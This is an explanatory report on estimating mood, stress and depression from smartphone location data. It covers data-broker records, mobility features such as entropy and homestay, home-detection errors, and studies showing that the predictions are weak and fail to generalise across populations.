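# Inferring mental state and mood from smartphone location traces: accuracy, privacy and misuse

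## What a phone's location record holds and which inferences are at issue

Smartphones calculate their position many times a day, and apps can store those positions as a record of where the owner has been. For more than a decade, psychiatrists and computer scientists have used such records to estimate how depressed, stressed or happy a person is. They call the wider field digital phenotyping, or smart sensing. They reason that a change in mood often changes what people do and where they go, and that a phone can record those movements without its owner having to answer any questions. Companies also trade this kind of record, so an employer or advertiser could end up using a method that a psychiatrist built for patients.

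### The location trace

A location trace is a time-stamped series of positions that one phone records from GPS, Wi-Fi or cell signals. GPS, which times signals from satellites, works best outdoors. Indoors, the phone relies more on Wi-Fi, detecting nearby hotspots and looking them up in a database of known hotspot positions. Cell towers give a less precise position. Apple's *Location Services & Privacy* lists GPS, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi hotspots and cell towers as the inputs on an iPhone. Android phones can add motion sensors such as the accelerometer, according to Android Developers, Google's documentation site for app makers. The app maker chooses how much precision to request, and more precision uses more battery. Android's most accurate setting uses every available input, while its low-power setting relies largely on cell towers and locates the phone only to about the level of a city.

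Each entry in a location trace is called a fix. According to Android Developers' *Location*, every fix from Android's location service includes a latitude, a longitude, a time and an estimate of its own accuracy, and some add altitude, speed and direction. Traces on sale have similar fields. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, sued Kochava, a data broker (a company that buys, combines and sells personal data about people who are not its customers). The FTC's *Second Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) reproduces the list of fields from one of Kochava's product pages. Each row held a device identifier and its type, a time, a latitude and longitude, an accuracy in meters and an internet address. Kochava's marketing promised an average of more than 90 such records per device per day, or about four an hour. In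 the *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), the settlement the FTC filed with the court in May 2026, Kochava neither admits nor denies the FTC's allegations.

An invented weekday might leave these rows, among others:

| Time | Latitude | Longitude | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:42 | 51.4812 | −2.6127 | 12 m |
| 08:15 | 51.4690 | −2.6010 | 25 m |
| 08:31 | 51.4545 | −2.5880 | 18 m |
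| 17:24 | 51.4546 | −2.5881 | 20 m |
| 17:58 | 51.4811 | −2.6126 | 14 m |

An analyst has to add the labels "home" and "work" to a location record, often by a crude rule. In marketing material quoted by the FTC, Kochava identified a device's home as its resting position between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., excluding known business addresses. A rule like that fails for a night-shift nurse, who is at work during those hours.

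How often a phone's location is recorded depends on who collects the data. Continuous GPS drains a battery quickly, so research apps limit its use. *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis* (Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues, 2026) used a year of data with a reading every 5 to 10 seconds while the phone was moving, then reduced it to one reading a minute. *Fourier Transform Analysis of GPS-Derived Mobility Patterns for Diagnosis and Mood Monitoring* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an app that read GPS once a second for one minute and then paused for ten minutes, which gives about 327 readings an hour when everything works. *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity* (Saeb et al., 2016) used one reading every five minutes.

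Ordinary apps usually get less location data. According to Android Developers' *Background location limits*, Android computes a new position for an app running in the background only a few times an hour, however often the app requests one, although an app that accepts updates in batches can receive a denser history. *A template and tutorial for preregistering studies using passive smartphone measures* repeats the common guideline of sampling at least twice as fast as the quickest change of interest. Four fixes an hour are enough to estimate hours spent at home but can easily miss a ten-minute stop at a pharmacy.

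Location records also have gaps. The app that Guth and colleagues used logged a new position only when the phone's motion sensor detected movement, so a night in bed left no rows. They filled each missing minute with the last known position, which expanded the dataset from 1.86 million points to 14.48 million. Roughly seven in eight points were therefore copies of an earlier fix. Reusing the last position is sensible when the phone is lying still, but phones also stop recording in airplane mode, with a flat battery or after a software error, as Lee and colleagues point out, and some owners switch location off. Operating systems also tend to cut an idle phone's sensors during sleep, a problem encountered in *Measuring Psychological Well-Being and Behaviors Using Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping*. As a result, the record can look the same whether someone spent the day in bed with depression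 or had a dead battery.

Phones also keep a summary of the trace. The iPhone's Significant Locations & Routes feature stores the places its owner has recently been, how often and when, and the routes between them. Apple states that it cannot read this record because it is encrypted. The owner can still choose to share recently visited places, such as restaurants or parks, with an app, which then does not have to infer them from coordinates.

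### Mood, stress, happiness, symptoms, diagnosis

Sadness at lunchtime and a depressive disorder are different things, and researchers measure them differently. A model is trained on whichever measure its makers choose, and its mood score estimates only that measure.

Researchers usually measure passing mood with momentary mood reports, in which people answer short questions about their current mood or stress on their phones during the day. This method, called ecological momentary assessment (EMA), prompts people to report what they are experiencing in real time and in their natural surroundings (Alam, Haque and colleagues, 2026, *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*). Lee and colleagues, for instance, had participants rate depression, mania, fatigue and irritability from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("seriously") at 12:45 p.m., and used a 5 p.m. report when the earlier one was missing.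 A model trained on such answers estimates how someone would rate their mood around the middle of the day.

Researchers measure stress over a day with the same kind of prompt, either averaging several reports or asking one question in the evening about the whole day. The results can differ because someone who had one bad meeting may remember an otherwise calm day as stressful. The DASS-21, a common longer questionnaire, also measures stress, but it covers the past week as a whole and so cannot show how stress differed from day to day.

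Happiness is similarly ambiguous. A researcher can ask how happy people feel right now or how satisfied they are with their lives, and a new parent awake at four in the morning may answer the two questions very differently. Only life satisfaction comes close to what most people mean by wellbeing.

Most studies measure depressive symptoms with a questionnaire. On the PHQ-9, people rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". Totals run from 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms, according to *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a 2025 paper on patients at US sleep centers. The PHQ-8 omits the ninth item, on thoughts of death or self-harm, so its maximum is 24.

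A diagnosis requires a trained interviewer to work through the criteria in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5), the American psychiatric handbook, often with a fixed script such as the SCID. In the data that Guth and colleagues used, a clinical psychologist interviewed each patient every two weeks and assigned each of the preceding 14 days to depression, (hypo)mania or neither. Daily labels matter because if researchers misdate the start of an episode by even three days, a model that seems to have predicted the episode may only have detected one already under way.

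Many papers and most headlines do not clearly distinguish a questionnaire result from a diagnosis. A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more is a positive screen for depression, not a diagnosis. *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (2020) starts from the premise that symptom questionnaires are not tools for diagnostic classification. According to pooled figures in the sleep-center paper, when checked against semi-structured interviews, the cut-off of 10 correctly identifies about 88% of people in a current depressive episode and about 86% of those who are not. So a model that reproduced PHQ-9 results perfectly would make the same errors as the questionnaire.

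Movement can reflect only some symptoms of depression. Depression can involve low energy and social withdrawal, which plausibly keep people at home. It can also involve guilt, poor concentration and loss of appetite, but it is hard to see how these would change a location record. Saeb et al. accept that phone sensors cannot capture many of the symptoms.

### Two routes from movement to mental state

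Place-based inference draws conclusions about a person from the kinds of places they visit. If a phone spends fifty minutes at a psychiatric outpatient clinic every Tuesday afternoon, anyone with the trace and a map can guess, without a model or training data, that its owner is in treatment. The FTC alleges that Kochava's data made this possible for locations associated with mental health and for addiction recovery centers, and that the trace could show how long someone stayed and whether they came back.

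The guess can be wrong, because the phone's owner might clean the clinic or drive a brother there. Even a correct guess is about treatment, not mood, and a patient who turns up every Tuesday may be doing well.

Pattern-based inference uses the overall pattern of someone's movements, so a change in routine is enough, even if none of the places they visit is revealing. For example, a woman might commute on weekdays, swim on Wednesdays and see friends on Saturdays. Over three weeks, she stops swimming, then stops seeing friends, and by the end she leaves home only for work. A model might then raise her depression score. Guth and colleagues give a deliberately simplified example for bipolar disorder, in which a regular commute indicates stable mood, frequent visits to different bars indicate mania, and days spent mostly at home indicate depression.

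The woman's three weeks of shrinking routine have far more innocent explanations than a clinic visit does. She could have had flu, broken an ankle, or started seeing a boyfriend who lives on her street. A pattern can therefore support only a statement of probability, and the quality of that statement depends on the model and on the people whose data trained it. Inference from patterns is also harder to block, because a company can delete every clinic from a dataset and still leave her shrinking routine visible.

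Before using a trace in a model, researchers reduce it to mobility features, which are numbers such as the share of time spent at home or the count of different places visited.

### Who wants the inference, and why

The medical case for inferring mood from location data is that doctors often see people too late and too rarely. Saeb et al. cite a median delay of eight years before treatment for depression in the United States, based on figures from 2005. Treatment usually depends on patients coming forward and describing their symptoms accurately, which the hopelessness and loss of motivation of depression can make harder. For people already in care, the hope is to catch a relapse early. Guth and colleagues want to detect emerging episodes of bipolar disorder early enough for treatment to stop them from becoming full-blown. A psychiatrist who sees a patient every few weeks has little chance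 of doing that from appointments alone.

Researchers want to infer mood from location partly because questionnaires depend on memory and candor, and people tire of answering them. In *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms*, Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues (2024) note that recall bias and the wish to give a socially acceptable answer affect clinical interviews as well. Recording location takes no effort from participants after the first day. Researchers still need questionnaires or interviews to train and check a model, so location tracking reduces participants' effort only afterwards, if the model proves reliable.

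Companies' interest in where people go is easier to document than their interest in people's moods. Kochava sold "audience segments", lists of the advertising identifiers of people who share some characteristic. According to the FTC, customers could select people by the kinds of places they had visited, such as health locations, and the interest categories included "Bereavement" and "Divorce". Kochava said it built segments from geography, demographics, points of interest, and app and web use, which is different from computing a mood score from movement patterns.

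An employer might want a mood score inferred from location data to warn of burnout before it leads to sick leave. An insurer could use a depression score when pricing risk or contesting claims. Advertisers would pay to reach people when they are inclined to buy, which may well be when their mood is low. These possible motives don't establish that any of them uses such scores.

### Correlation, AUC and the two kinds of comparison

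Studies in this field mostly report their results as correlations or as AUCs.

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely the relationship between two quantities follows a straight line. It runs from −1 (all points lie on a falling line) through 0 (no straight-line link) to 1 (all points lie on a rising line). Suppose four people spend 10, 12, 14 and 16 hours a day at home and score 4, 9, 6 and 11 on the PHQ-9. Scores tend to rise with time at home, but the third person scores lower than the second, and *r* is about 0.75. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line link with the other accounts for, so a modest correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9%.

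When a model sorts people into two groups, such as depressed and not depressed, its AUC is the chance that it ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a model gives two depressed people scores of 0.8 and 0.5, and three other people 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the depressed person scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a depressed person and one of the others, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUC measures only ranking, so it doesn't show what cutoff score to use for flagging people or how many of those flagged have the condition.

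Either number can come from comparing different people or from following the same person over time, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. For the between-person comparison, Terhorst and colleagues ask whether people who spend more time at home tend to be more depressed. The within-person question is whether a person tends to be more depressed in weeks when they spend more time at home.

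Time at home can be linked to fewer depressive symptoms when comparing people, yet to more symptoms when following one person over time. In a hypothetical example, Anna is retired and content, and Ben is a courier with moderate depression. In an ordinary fortnight, Anna is at home 20 hours a day and scores 3 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, while Ben is at home 11 hours a day and scores 10. Between the two of them, more time at home goes with fewer symptoms. In a bad fortnight, Anna's time at home rises to 22 hours and her score to 6, while Ben's time at home rises to 14 hours and his score to 13. Within each of them, more time at home goes with more symptoms.

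A company screening strangers may have only a few weeks of data on each person and no record of how they behave when well, so it relies on the between-person link. A clinic watching for relapse has months of location data from one patient and needs the within-person link. A strong correlation across a thousand other people does not show whether the clinic's relapse alerts will work for that patient.

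## Calculating mobility features from a location trace

At one fix every five minutes, a week of location data is a list of 2,016 positions. To turn that list into a mood score, an analyst deletes the bad fixes, separates rest from movement, groups the resting fixes into places and works out which place is home. The analyst then calculates mobility features and feeds them to a model. Many of the formulas come from *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior* (Saeb, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which tracked adults in the United States for two weeks. A decade later, *Multimodal Digital Phenotyping Study in Patients With Major Depressive Episodes* still used location variance, normalized entropy, distance and time at home.

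### From fixes to places

A phone that loses its satellite signal may fall back on a cell tower and briefly report a position far from its true one, which appears in the data as an impossibly fast trip. Guth and colleagues therefore deleted any fix that implied travel faster than 300 km/h from the previous one. *Green space exposure predicts manic episodes in bipolar disorder* used the same filter and also dropped every fix outside Germany, because its maps of green space stopped at the border, so any time spent abroad would be missing from its data.

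Smaller errors matter when separating rest from movement. The reported position of a phone lying on a desk drifts, which can look like bursts of speed. *Dynamic Bidirectional Associations Between Global Positioning System Mobility and Ecological Momentary Assessment* kept only fixes with an estimated error of 50 meters or less, averaged them over ten-second intervals, and counted a shift of under 60 meters in five minutes as a pause. Saeb and colleagues instead treated any speed under 1 km/h as stationary, which allows a shift of about 83 meters between fixes five minutes apart. Both rules count someone stuck in a traffic jam as at rest.

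The analyst then groups the stationary fixes into places, usually with one of two clustering algorithms. K-means divides the fixes among a chosen number of centers so that the fixes lie as close to their centers as possible. Nobody knows in advance how many places a person visits, so Saeb and colleagues started with one center and added more until every fix was within 500 meters of its center. DBSCAN, which doesn't require choosing the number of places, joins fixes that have enough neighbors within a set radius and discards isolated ones as noise. Phan and Le (2025), in *From Coordinates to Context*, object that this discards rare outings, which may be the ones that bear on mood.

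One of the places has to be labeled as home. Saeb and colleagues chose the place where the phone spent the most time between midnight and 6 a.m., provided it was also among the person's three most visited. This rule identified exactly one home for every participant, but the sample included no night workers.

### The formulas

| Feature | Formula |
|---|---|
| Homestay | time at home ÷ time at all places |
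| Number of places | *N*, the count of clusters |
| Location variance | ln(variance of latitude + variance of longitude) |
| Entropy | −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of time at each place |
| Normalized entropy | entropy ÷ ln *N* |
| Total distance | sum of the distances between consecutive fixes |
| Circadian movement | ln(*E* for latitude + *E* for longitude), where *E* is the strength of the 24-hour cycle |

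Location variance measures how widely someone's resting positions scatter around their average position. Taking its logarithm stops a few long-distance travelers from dominating a sample. The formula uses degrees, and in southern England a degree of longitude covers about 70 km while a degree of latitude covers about 111 km, so a trip east counts for more than an equally long trip north. *Inferring Mobility Measures from GPS Traces with Missing Data* (Barnett and Onnela, 2016) largely avoids this problem by first projecting each person's trace onto a flat plane fitted to the area where that person moves.

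Entropy measures how evenly people divide their time among places. Someone who spends 80% of it at home and 20% at work has an entropy of 0.50. An even split gives 0.69, or ln 2, the maximum for two places. Dividing entropy by ln *N*, where *N* is the person's number of places, gives a scale from 0 to 1. If a person has only one place, ln *N* is zero and the division fails, so the analyst has to set the value to 0. Participants in the 2015 study had between one and nine places, so this case does occur.

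Circadian movement measures how closely a person's location follows a 24-hour cycle. The analyst splits the changes in latitude over time into cycles of different lengths, using the Lomb-Scargle method because it can handle unevenly spaced readings, and averages the power in cycles lasting between 23.5 and 24.5 hours. The analyst then does the same for longitude, adds the two averages and takes the logarithm. People who leave and return at the same times every day get a high value. Unless the analyst rescales the data first, people with long commutes also get a high value, and people who hardly leave the house get a low one however regular their days are.

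Mobility features also depend on the period over which they are calculated. In their 2016 follow-up, Saeb et al. used two-week blocks because a diagnosis of depression requires two weeks of symptoms. They also separated weekends from weekdays, when work or classes determine more of a person's movements.

### One person over two weeks

This example uses an invented office worker, Maya. The table gives each place's position relative to her home and its share of her stationary time.

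| Place | Degrees north | Degrees east | Week one | Week two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 | 60% | 90% |
| Office | −0.03 | 0.03 | 25% | 8% |
| Sister's flat | 0.05 | 0.04 | 10% | 0% |
| Gym | 0.01 | −0.01 | 5% | 2% |

In week one, her entropy is 0.60 × 0.51 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.10 × 2.30 + 0.05 × 3.00, or 1.03. Dividing by ln 4 gives a normalized entropy of 0.75. In week two, she visits three places and her entropy is 0.90 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 2.53 + 0.02 × 3.91, or 0.38. Dividing by ln 3 gives 0.34. Her homestay rises from 60% to 90%. Her location variance falls from −7.20 to −8.89, so the scatter before taking the logarithm falls by about four fifths. With fewer trips to the office, her total distance and circadian movement would probably fall too.

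A model then combines the features. The simplest one in the 2015 study is a weighted sum, *a*₀ + *a*₁*F*₁ + *a*₂*F*₂ and so on, where each *F* is a feature and the weights are chosen to bring the results as close as possible to the PHQ-9 scores in the training data. For a yes-or-no answer, the researchers passed a similar sum through a logistic function, which turns it into a probability, and counted anything above 0.5 as depressive symptoms. If low entropy went with high PHQ-9 scores in the training data, Maya's second week raises her predicted score.

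Flu, an injury or a week of working from home could produce the same numbers. The features are calculated from the phone's location, so Maya might also have gone to the office and her sister's as usual but left her phone at home.

Normalized entropy can also fall when someone goes out more. Suppose Maya makes a single ten-minute stop at a pharmacy in week one, and the algorithm counts it as a fifth place. Her entropy barely changes, but the analyst now divides it by ln 5 instead of ln 4, so the normalized figure drops from 0.75 to 0.65, closer to the figure for her week at home.

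### Choices that change the numbers

If Maya's sister lived 400 meters away, a 500-meter radius would merge the two flats into one place. Homestay in week one would become 70% and entropy would fall from 1.03 to 0.75, though Maya had done nothing different. A 50-meter radius would keep the flats separate. If the home rule mistakenly labeled her sister's flat as home, homestay would be 10%.

Such mistakes can be large. Recalde, Sameen and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Validation of a Grid-based Home Detection via Stay-Time (GHOST) Software*, compared six home-finding algorithms with the homes that people had reported. For ten volunteers in Florida, Mississippi and Colorado, the average error ranged from 22 meters for the team's own GHOST to 27 km for an algorithm that looks for long stays. DBSCAN's average error was 4.2 km. On noisier data from Boston, GHOST's average error rose to 787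 meters and one clustering method's rose to 493 km. A few homes placed in the wrong city can produce averages this large, so the averages don't describe the typical user. But homestay would be meaningless for the people whose homes were misplaced that badly.

GHOST estimates where a phone's owner lives by dividing the map into squares and picking the one where the phone's night fixes span the longest time. If there are no night fixes, it uses weekend daytime fixes. When the researchers tested this by deleting all the night data, accuracy improved to 14 meters for the eight volunteers with enough weekend data and to 382 meters in Boston. The weekend fallback would not help a night-shift nurse, because GHOST would still use the nurse's many night fixes, all of them at the hospital.

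Verma, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of home detection algorithms using smartphone GPS data*, call the usual algorithms "often arbitrary and unexamined". In their tests on eight datasets, continuity of the data mattered more than its volume, and the choice of algorithm substantially changed an estimate of hurricane evacuation.

Most phone location data is not continuous. *Smartphone-based measures as real-world indicators of functional status in advanced cancer patients* alternated one minute of recording with ten minutes off, and *Measuring Environmental and Behavioral Drivers of Chronic Diseases Using Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping* recorded a location about every 15 minutes. The missing movements have to be estimated. A crude method is to draw a straight line from one known position to the next. Barnett and Onnela instead divide a trace into straight movements and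 pauses, then fill each gap with movements and pauses drawn at random from the same person's record, favoring those close to the gap in time or place. They adjust the simulated path so that it ends at the next known position. Repeating the random draw many times shows how uncertain each mobility feature is.

To test the method, they had one volunteer record almost continuously for a week, deleted most of the data to imitate different recording schedules, filled the gaps and recalculated the features. These are the median daily errors:

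| Feature | 1 min on, 10 off | 1 min on, 30 off | 2 min on, 10 off | 2 min on, 30 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at home | 2.8% | 7.5% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| Total distance | 15.0% | 24.6% | 8.6% | 21.8% |
| Number of places | 32.1% | 21.4% | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| Entropy | 1.7% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 5.5% |

With only one volunteer, some of these results are luck, surely including the perfect count of places on one of the sparsest schedules. Still, the gaps distorted time at home and entropy far less than distance. This makes sense because a few scattered fixes can show that someone was at the office all afternoon, but they miss the bends in the route there. In a larger test on 855 outings by 182 people, the best version of the method had about a tenth of the average error of straight lines.

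All of this assumes that the gaps are unrelated to what the person was doing. This holds when gaps come from a fixed recording schedule, but not when the owner switches off the phone, and Barnett and Onnela warn that their method may be unsuitable for people who often do this. They also treat a gap as one long pause if the pauses before and after it are within 50 meters of each other. If Maya's battery dies as she leaves home for a party and she recharges the phone when she returns, the method counts her as having stayed home. If someone is too depressed to charge a phone, the missing data may be a symptom, and excluding such people could bias a study. Saeb and colleagues recruited 40 people and had enough location data to analyze 18. The 12 people they excluded from every analysis did not differ significantly in age, gender or PHQ-9 score from the 28 they kept, but with groups this small,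 only a large difference would have been significant.

A phone left at home is harder to detect because it keeps reporting a valid position. *Smartphone-Based Passive Sensing of Activity Levels and Behavioral Activation During Psychosocial Interventions*, a study of older adults with depression, used one algorithm to check for signs of phone use and mark days when the phone appeared unused as missing. A second algorithm estimated what the person did on those days. Such an estimate is probably better than recording a day of total inactivity, but it is also a guess.

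The type of phone also affects the trace. In *The Impact of Individual Mobility on Long-Term Exposure to Ambient PM2.5*, an air-pollution study of 2,013 residents of western New York in 2016 and 2017, the Android app reported a position about every 35 minutes, accurate to 40 meters. The iPhone app reported one only after the phone had moved more than 500 meters, with an uncertainty of 650 meters. If two neighbors each walked 400 meters to a friend's house, the Android trace could show the visit while the iPhone trace missed it. Apps have changed since, but anyone using a model to compare people across both systems still has to rule out that it is partly detecting the type of phone.

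### Place labels and written narratives

Of the formulas above, only homestay depends on what a place is for. Maya's entropy would be the same if her gym were a bar. Newer systems add information about a place's purpose using map data and a language model.

Phan and Le labelled the places in the traces of 48 students at Dartmouth College. They looked up each position in OpenStreetMap, a free map database, which gave 103 types of place. They then asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort each type into home, school, shop, workplace, recreation, travel or other, and saved the answers as a lookup table. The model's labels matched their manual labels for 94 of the 103 types (91.3%). With the table they could calculate hours of recreation or work, by day and by night, and explain a stress score in terms a clinician can understand, such as a 40% drop in recreational time. However, the table labels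 every dormitory "home", so an evening in a friend's dormitory counts as time at home.

Zhang, Kojima and D'Alfonso (2024), in *AWARE Narrator and the Utilization of Large Language Models*, turn the whole phone log into prose. Their script writes one timed line per event, such as the student making a ten-minute call or being stationary at a certain street address 3,099.9 meters from home. A language model condenses each day's lines into a summary and, given a second prompt, rates mental health from seven summaries. This keeps the order and context that a weekly average loses, but errors in the script carry over into the text. The script labels any speed between 1 and 3 meters per second as running, although an ordinary walking pace is about 1.4. GPT-4o cited the student's "walking" and "running" as signs of physical activity, and suggested that a flat battery might show a lack of planning.

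In this demonstration on one student, using models from 2024, all nine combinations of summarizing and rating model rated the student's depression as mild or moderate, although the student's own questionnaire score was in the normal range. A related tool, NarrativeSense, uses the same kind of narrative to predict emotional states. *LENS* (2025) feeds raw sensor signals directly into a language model, which writes a mental-health narrative. The model was trained on over 100,000 pairs of sensor data and text from 258 people. Because it works from raw signals, a clinician who doubts the result has no homestay or entropy figure to check.

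These systems differ widely in what data they send to outside companies. Phan and Le ran the map database on their own server and sent Gemini only the names of place types, so Google received words like "dormitory" but no coordinates. AWARE Narrator can look up places through Google Maps, which sends Google the coordinates at the center of each cluster, and Phan and Le criticize NarrativeSense for passing on raw coordinates in the same way. The narratives then go to whichever company runs the language model. They can contain street addresses, times, notifications and typed text unless someone removes them first, although the phone numbers of contacts are encrypted. Zhang and colleagues propose running both the script and the language model on the phone. That would keep the narrative private, but looking up each place name in Google Maps would still send Google a set of coordinates.

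## Checking the evidence on depression, stress and happiness

There is more evidence on depression than on stress or happiness. In most studies, people who are more depressed move around less, but the link is weak, and the highest accuracy figures come from small groups of people with similar lives. Research on stress relies heavily on data from one class of 48 students. Happiness has the least evidence, and most of it concerns mood at a given moment rather than satisfaction with life.

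### Depression: strong correlations that shrank

The 2015 study by Saeb and colleagues found strong links between mobility features and PHQ-9 scores. Ignoring the sign, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.63, according to *Dynamic Bidirectional Associations Between Global Positioning System Mobility and Ecological Momentary Assessment*. But only 18 people had enough location data. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of about 0.2 to 0.8, so the true link could have been weak or very strong.

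Saeb et al. then tried the same features on data from StudentLife, in which Dartmouth College researchers followed 48 students (38 men and 10 women) from one computer science class for ten weeks. The students filled in the PHQ-9 at the start and end, and their final scores correlated with location variance (−0.43), entropy (−0.46), homestay (0.43) and circadian movement (−0.48). It was encouraging that the correlations had the same direction as before in data that different researchers had collected in a small town rather than a large city.

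These correlations are less certain than they appear, though. Only 38 students had a final score. Scores from the first questionnaire, available for 46, correlated significantly with just one feature, the number of places (−0.38). The paper also reports margins of no more than ±0.01 around its correlations, which is far too narrow for a sample this small. The standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.46 in 38 people runs from about 0.16 to 0.68.

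Most of the correlations were stronger on weekends. The correlation between entropy and final scores, for example, was −0.55 on weekends and −0.34 on weekdays. Saeb et al. had predicted this, reasoning that what people do on a free Saturday depends more on their own motivation, but they acknowledge that they had too few students to test whether the difference was real.

The researchers were more hopeful about early warning. Weekend movement at the beginning of the ten weeks correlated with final scores about as strongly as movement just before the final questionnaire. But students who stayed in and felt low all term would produce the same pattern, even though their mood hadn't changed. Only seven students' scores changed by five points or more, the study's threshold for a clinically meaningful change, and no feature correlated significantly with the change in scores. Stable differences between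 students don't fully explain the results, because movement late in the term had almost no correlation with scores at the start. With 38 students, it is hard to draw firm conclusions from either pattern.

Terhorst and colleagues pooled 19 studies with 2,930 participants in total, and the correlations came out much smaller:

| Mobility feature | People | Pooled correlation with depression | Range expected in a new study |
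|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 1,824 | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.20 |
| Location variance | 2,287 | −0.17 | −0.36 to 0.04 |
| Normalized entropy | 1,849 | −0.17 | −0.44 to 0.13 |
| Entropy | 2,254 | −0.13 | −0.35 to 0.10 |
| Number of places | 2,282 | −0.11 | −0.25 to 0.04 |
| Homestay | 2,216 | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.27 |
| Circadian movement | 1,201 | −0.36 | −0.91 to 0.64 |

Distance accounts for about 6% of the variation in depression scores and homestay for 1%. Circadian movement has the largest pooled correlation, but results vary so much between studies that the figure isn't statistically significant. Distance is the only feature in the table whose expected range excludes zero. For the others, a sound new study could find no link, or one in the opposite direction. The distance result depends heavily on a single dataset of 1,046 people, more than half of the total participants.

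Most of the studies were too small to reliably detect a correlation of 0.20. That takes about 194 people, and 15 of the 19 studies (79%) had fewer. The median study had 72. With 72 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant, so if the true correlation is 0.15, every significant result from a study of that size exaggerates it.

Exaggeration does more damage if studies with weak results go unpublished. Terhorst and colleagues looked for signs of this with Egger's test, which checks whether small studies report different results from large ones. They found a difference for six of the seven features they tested. For five of them, including homestay and entropy, the smaller studies reported stronger links, as expected if weak results had gone unpublished. For distance, the smaller studies reported weaker links, so publication bias probably doesn't explain that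 correlation. Terhorst and colleagues also found no preregistration (a public analysis plan written in advance) for any of the studies, and only a third of the published papers they checked explained how missing data was handled.

### The same procedure in 57 students and 5,262 app users

*Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (Müller, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether results from students carry over to other people. The study used the same app, depression measure and modeling procedure on two samples. Predictions of depression from location data had an AUC of 0.82 among 57 students at a university in the northeastern United States. Among 5,262 people across the country, the AUC was 0.57, barely better than guessing.

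Both groups used MindDoc, an Android app that asks about mood and symptoms up to three times a day. After two weeks, the researchers counted people as depressed if they had shown at least two core symptoms, such as low mood or fatigue, and at least two others, such as poor sleep. This is the threshold for mild depression in the ICD-10, the World Health Organization's disease classification. The researchers used more than 57 million GPS points to calculate 170 mobility features, including distance, homestay, entropy and the regularity of each person's routine. They trained models on a random 80% of the people, tested the models on the other 20%, and repeated this 100 times.

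They tried three kinds of model. The simplest, a logistic regression, did best in both samples:

| Data given to the model | AUC, 57 students | AUC, 5,262 app users |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Step counts | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Demographics | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| All three | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Müller and colleagues' AUC of 0.57 fits the pooled correlations much better than the AUC of 0.82 does. If depression scores follow a bell curve and half of the sample counts as depressed, correlations of 0.10 and 0.25 correspond to AUCs of about 0.55 and 0.61. An AUC of 0.82 would need a correlation of nearly 0.7.

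The student result is questionable for other reasons too. The model had three times as many features as students, and each test covered only 11 or 12 students. Adding steps and demographics lowered the AUC to 0.72, which Müller and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training data. One of the most useful features was the number of GPS records, which was lower for depressed students. The app recorded a position when the phone changed location, so a low count could mean that a student moved less or that the phone was off. The timing may also matter, because the students took part in the spring semester of 2020, when the pandemic closed many American campuses, while data from the other sample ended in February.

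Everyone in the national sample had chosen to download a mood-tracking app, so even those without depression may differ from the general public. About 69% were women and 60% were aged 18 to 25. The study also separated people with no depression from those with at least mild depression, and severe depression may be easier to detect. But a company that buys location data would be dealing with a more varied population, and it would not know who had been keeping a mood diary.

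### Why separate models for subgroups did not help

Müller and colleagues first checked whether the national model worked well for some groups and badly for others, since two kilometers a day may be very little for a 22-year-old in a city and a lot for a 78-year-old in the country. They compared nearly 200 subgroups defined by age, gender, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation, urban or rural home, or a pair of these. The model did no better on larger groups than on smaller ones. Rural groups appeared repeatedly among the worst results, but otherwise the model was about equally weak for everyone.

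They then trained a separate model for each subgroup. The AUCs ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and averaged 0.52, below the single national model's 0.57. The small subgroups provided too little training data, but this can't fully explain the result, because the large subgroups did no better. The two more complex kinds of model, which could already have learned patterns specific to groups such as young women in cities, hadn't beaten the simple one either.

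Grouping people by how they moved also failed to improve accuracy meaningfully. The researchers first removed the part of each mobility feature that was associated with depression, so that the groups would not simply separate depressed people from the rest, and then divided the sample into 2 to 15 clusters. With many clusters, accuracy fell. Restricting the analysis to people with more GPS records didn't help either.

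They attribute this to how much students at one university share besides their age, including a campus, term dates, rules and often similar timetables. If most students go to lectures, the dining hall and the library, one who stops going stands out. But two 24-year-old women in cities are in the same demographic subgroup even if one works nights in a bar and the other does accounts from home. Staying home all day means something different for each, and a model cannot distinguish them by age and gender.

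This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. A fair test would need many people who share an institution, such as the staff of one large warehouse on the same shift. If the explanation is right, an employer with a uniform workforce might get better results than an advertiser with a national database. But a single sample of 57 students is weak evidence for expecting an AUC near 0.82.

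### Following one person over time

Comparing people with themselves should remove many of these differences. The bar worker's late nights and the accountant's days at home would become part of their personal baselines, and a model would use only departures from those baselines. Terhorst and colleagues could not pool the evidence for this because they found only three suitable studies, each with a different method of analysis.

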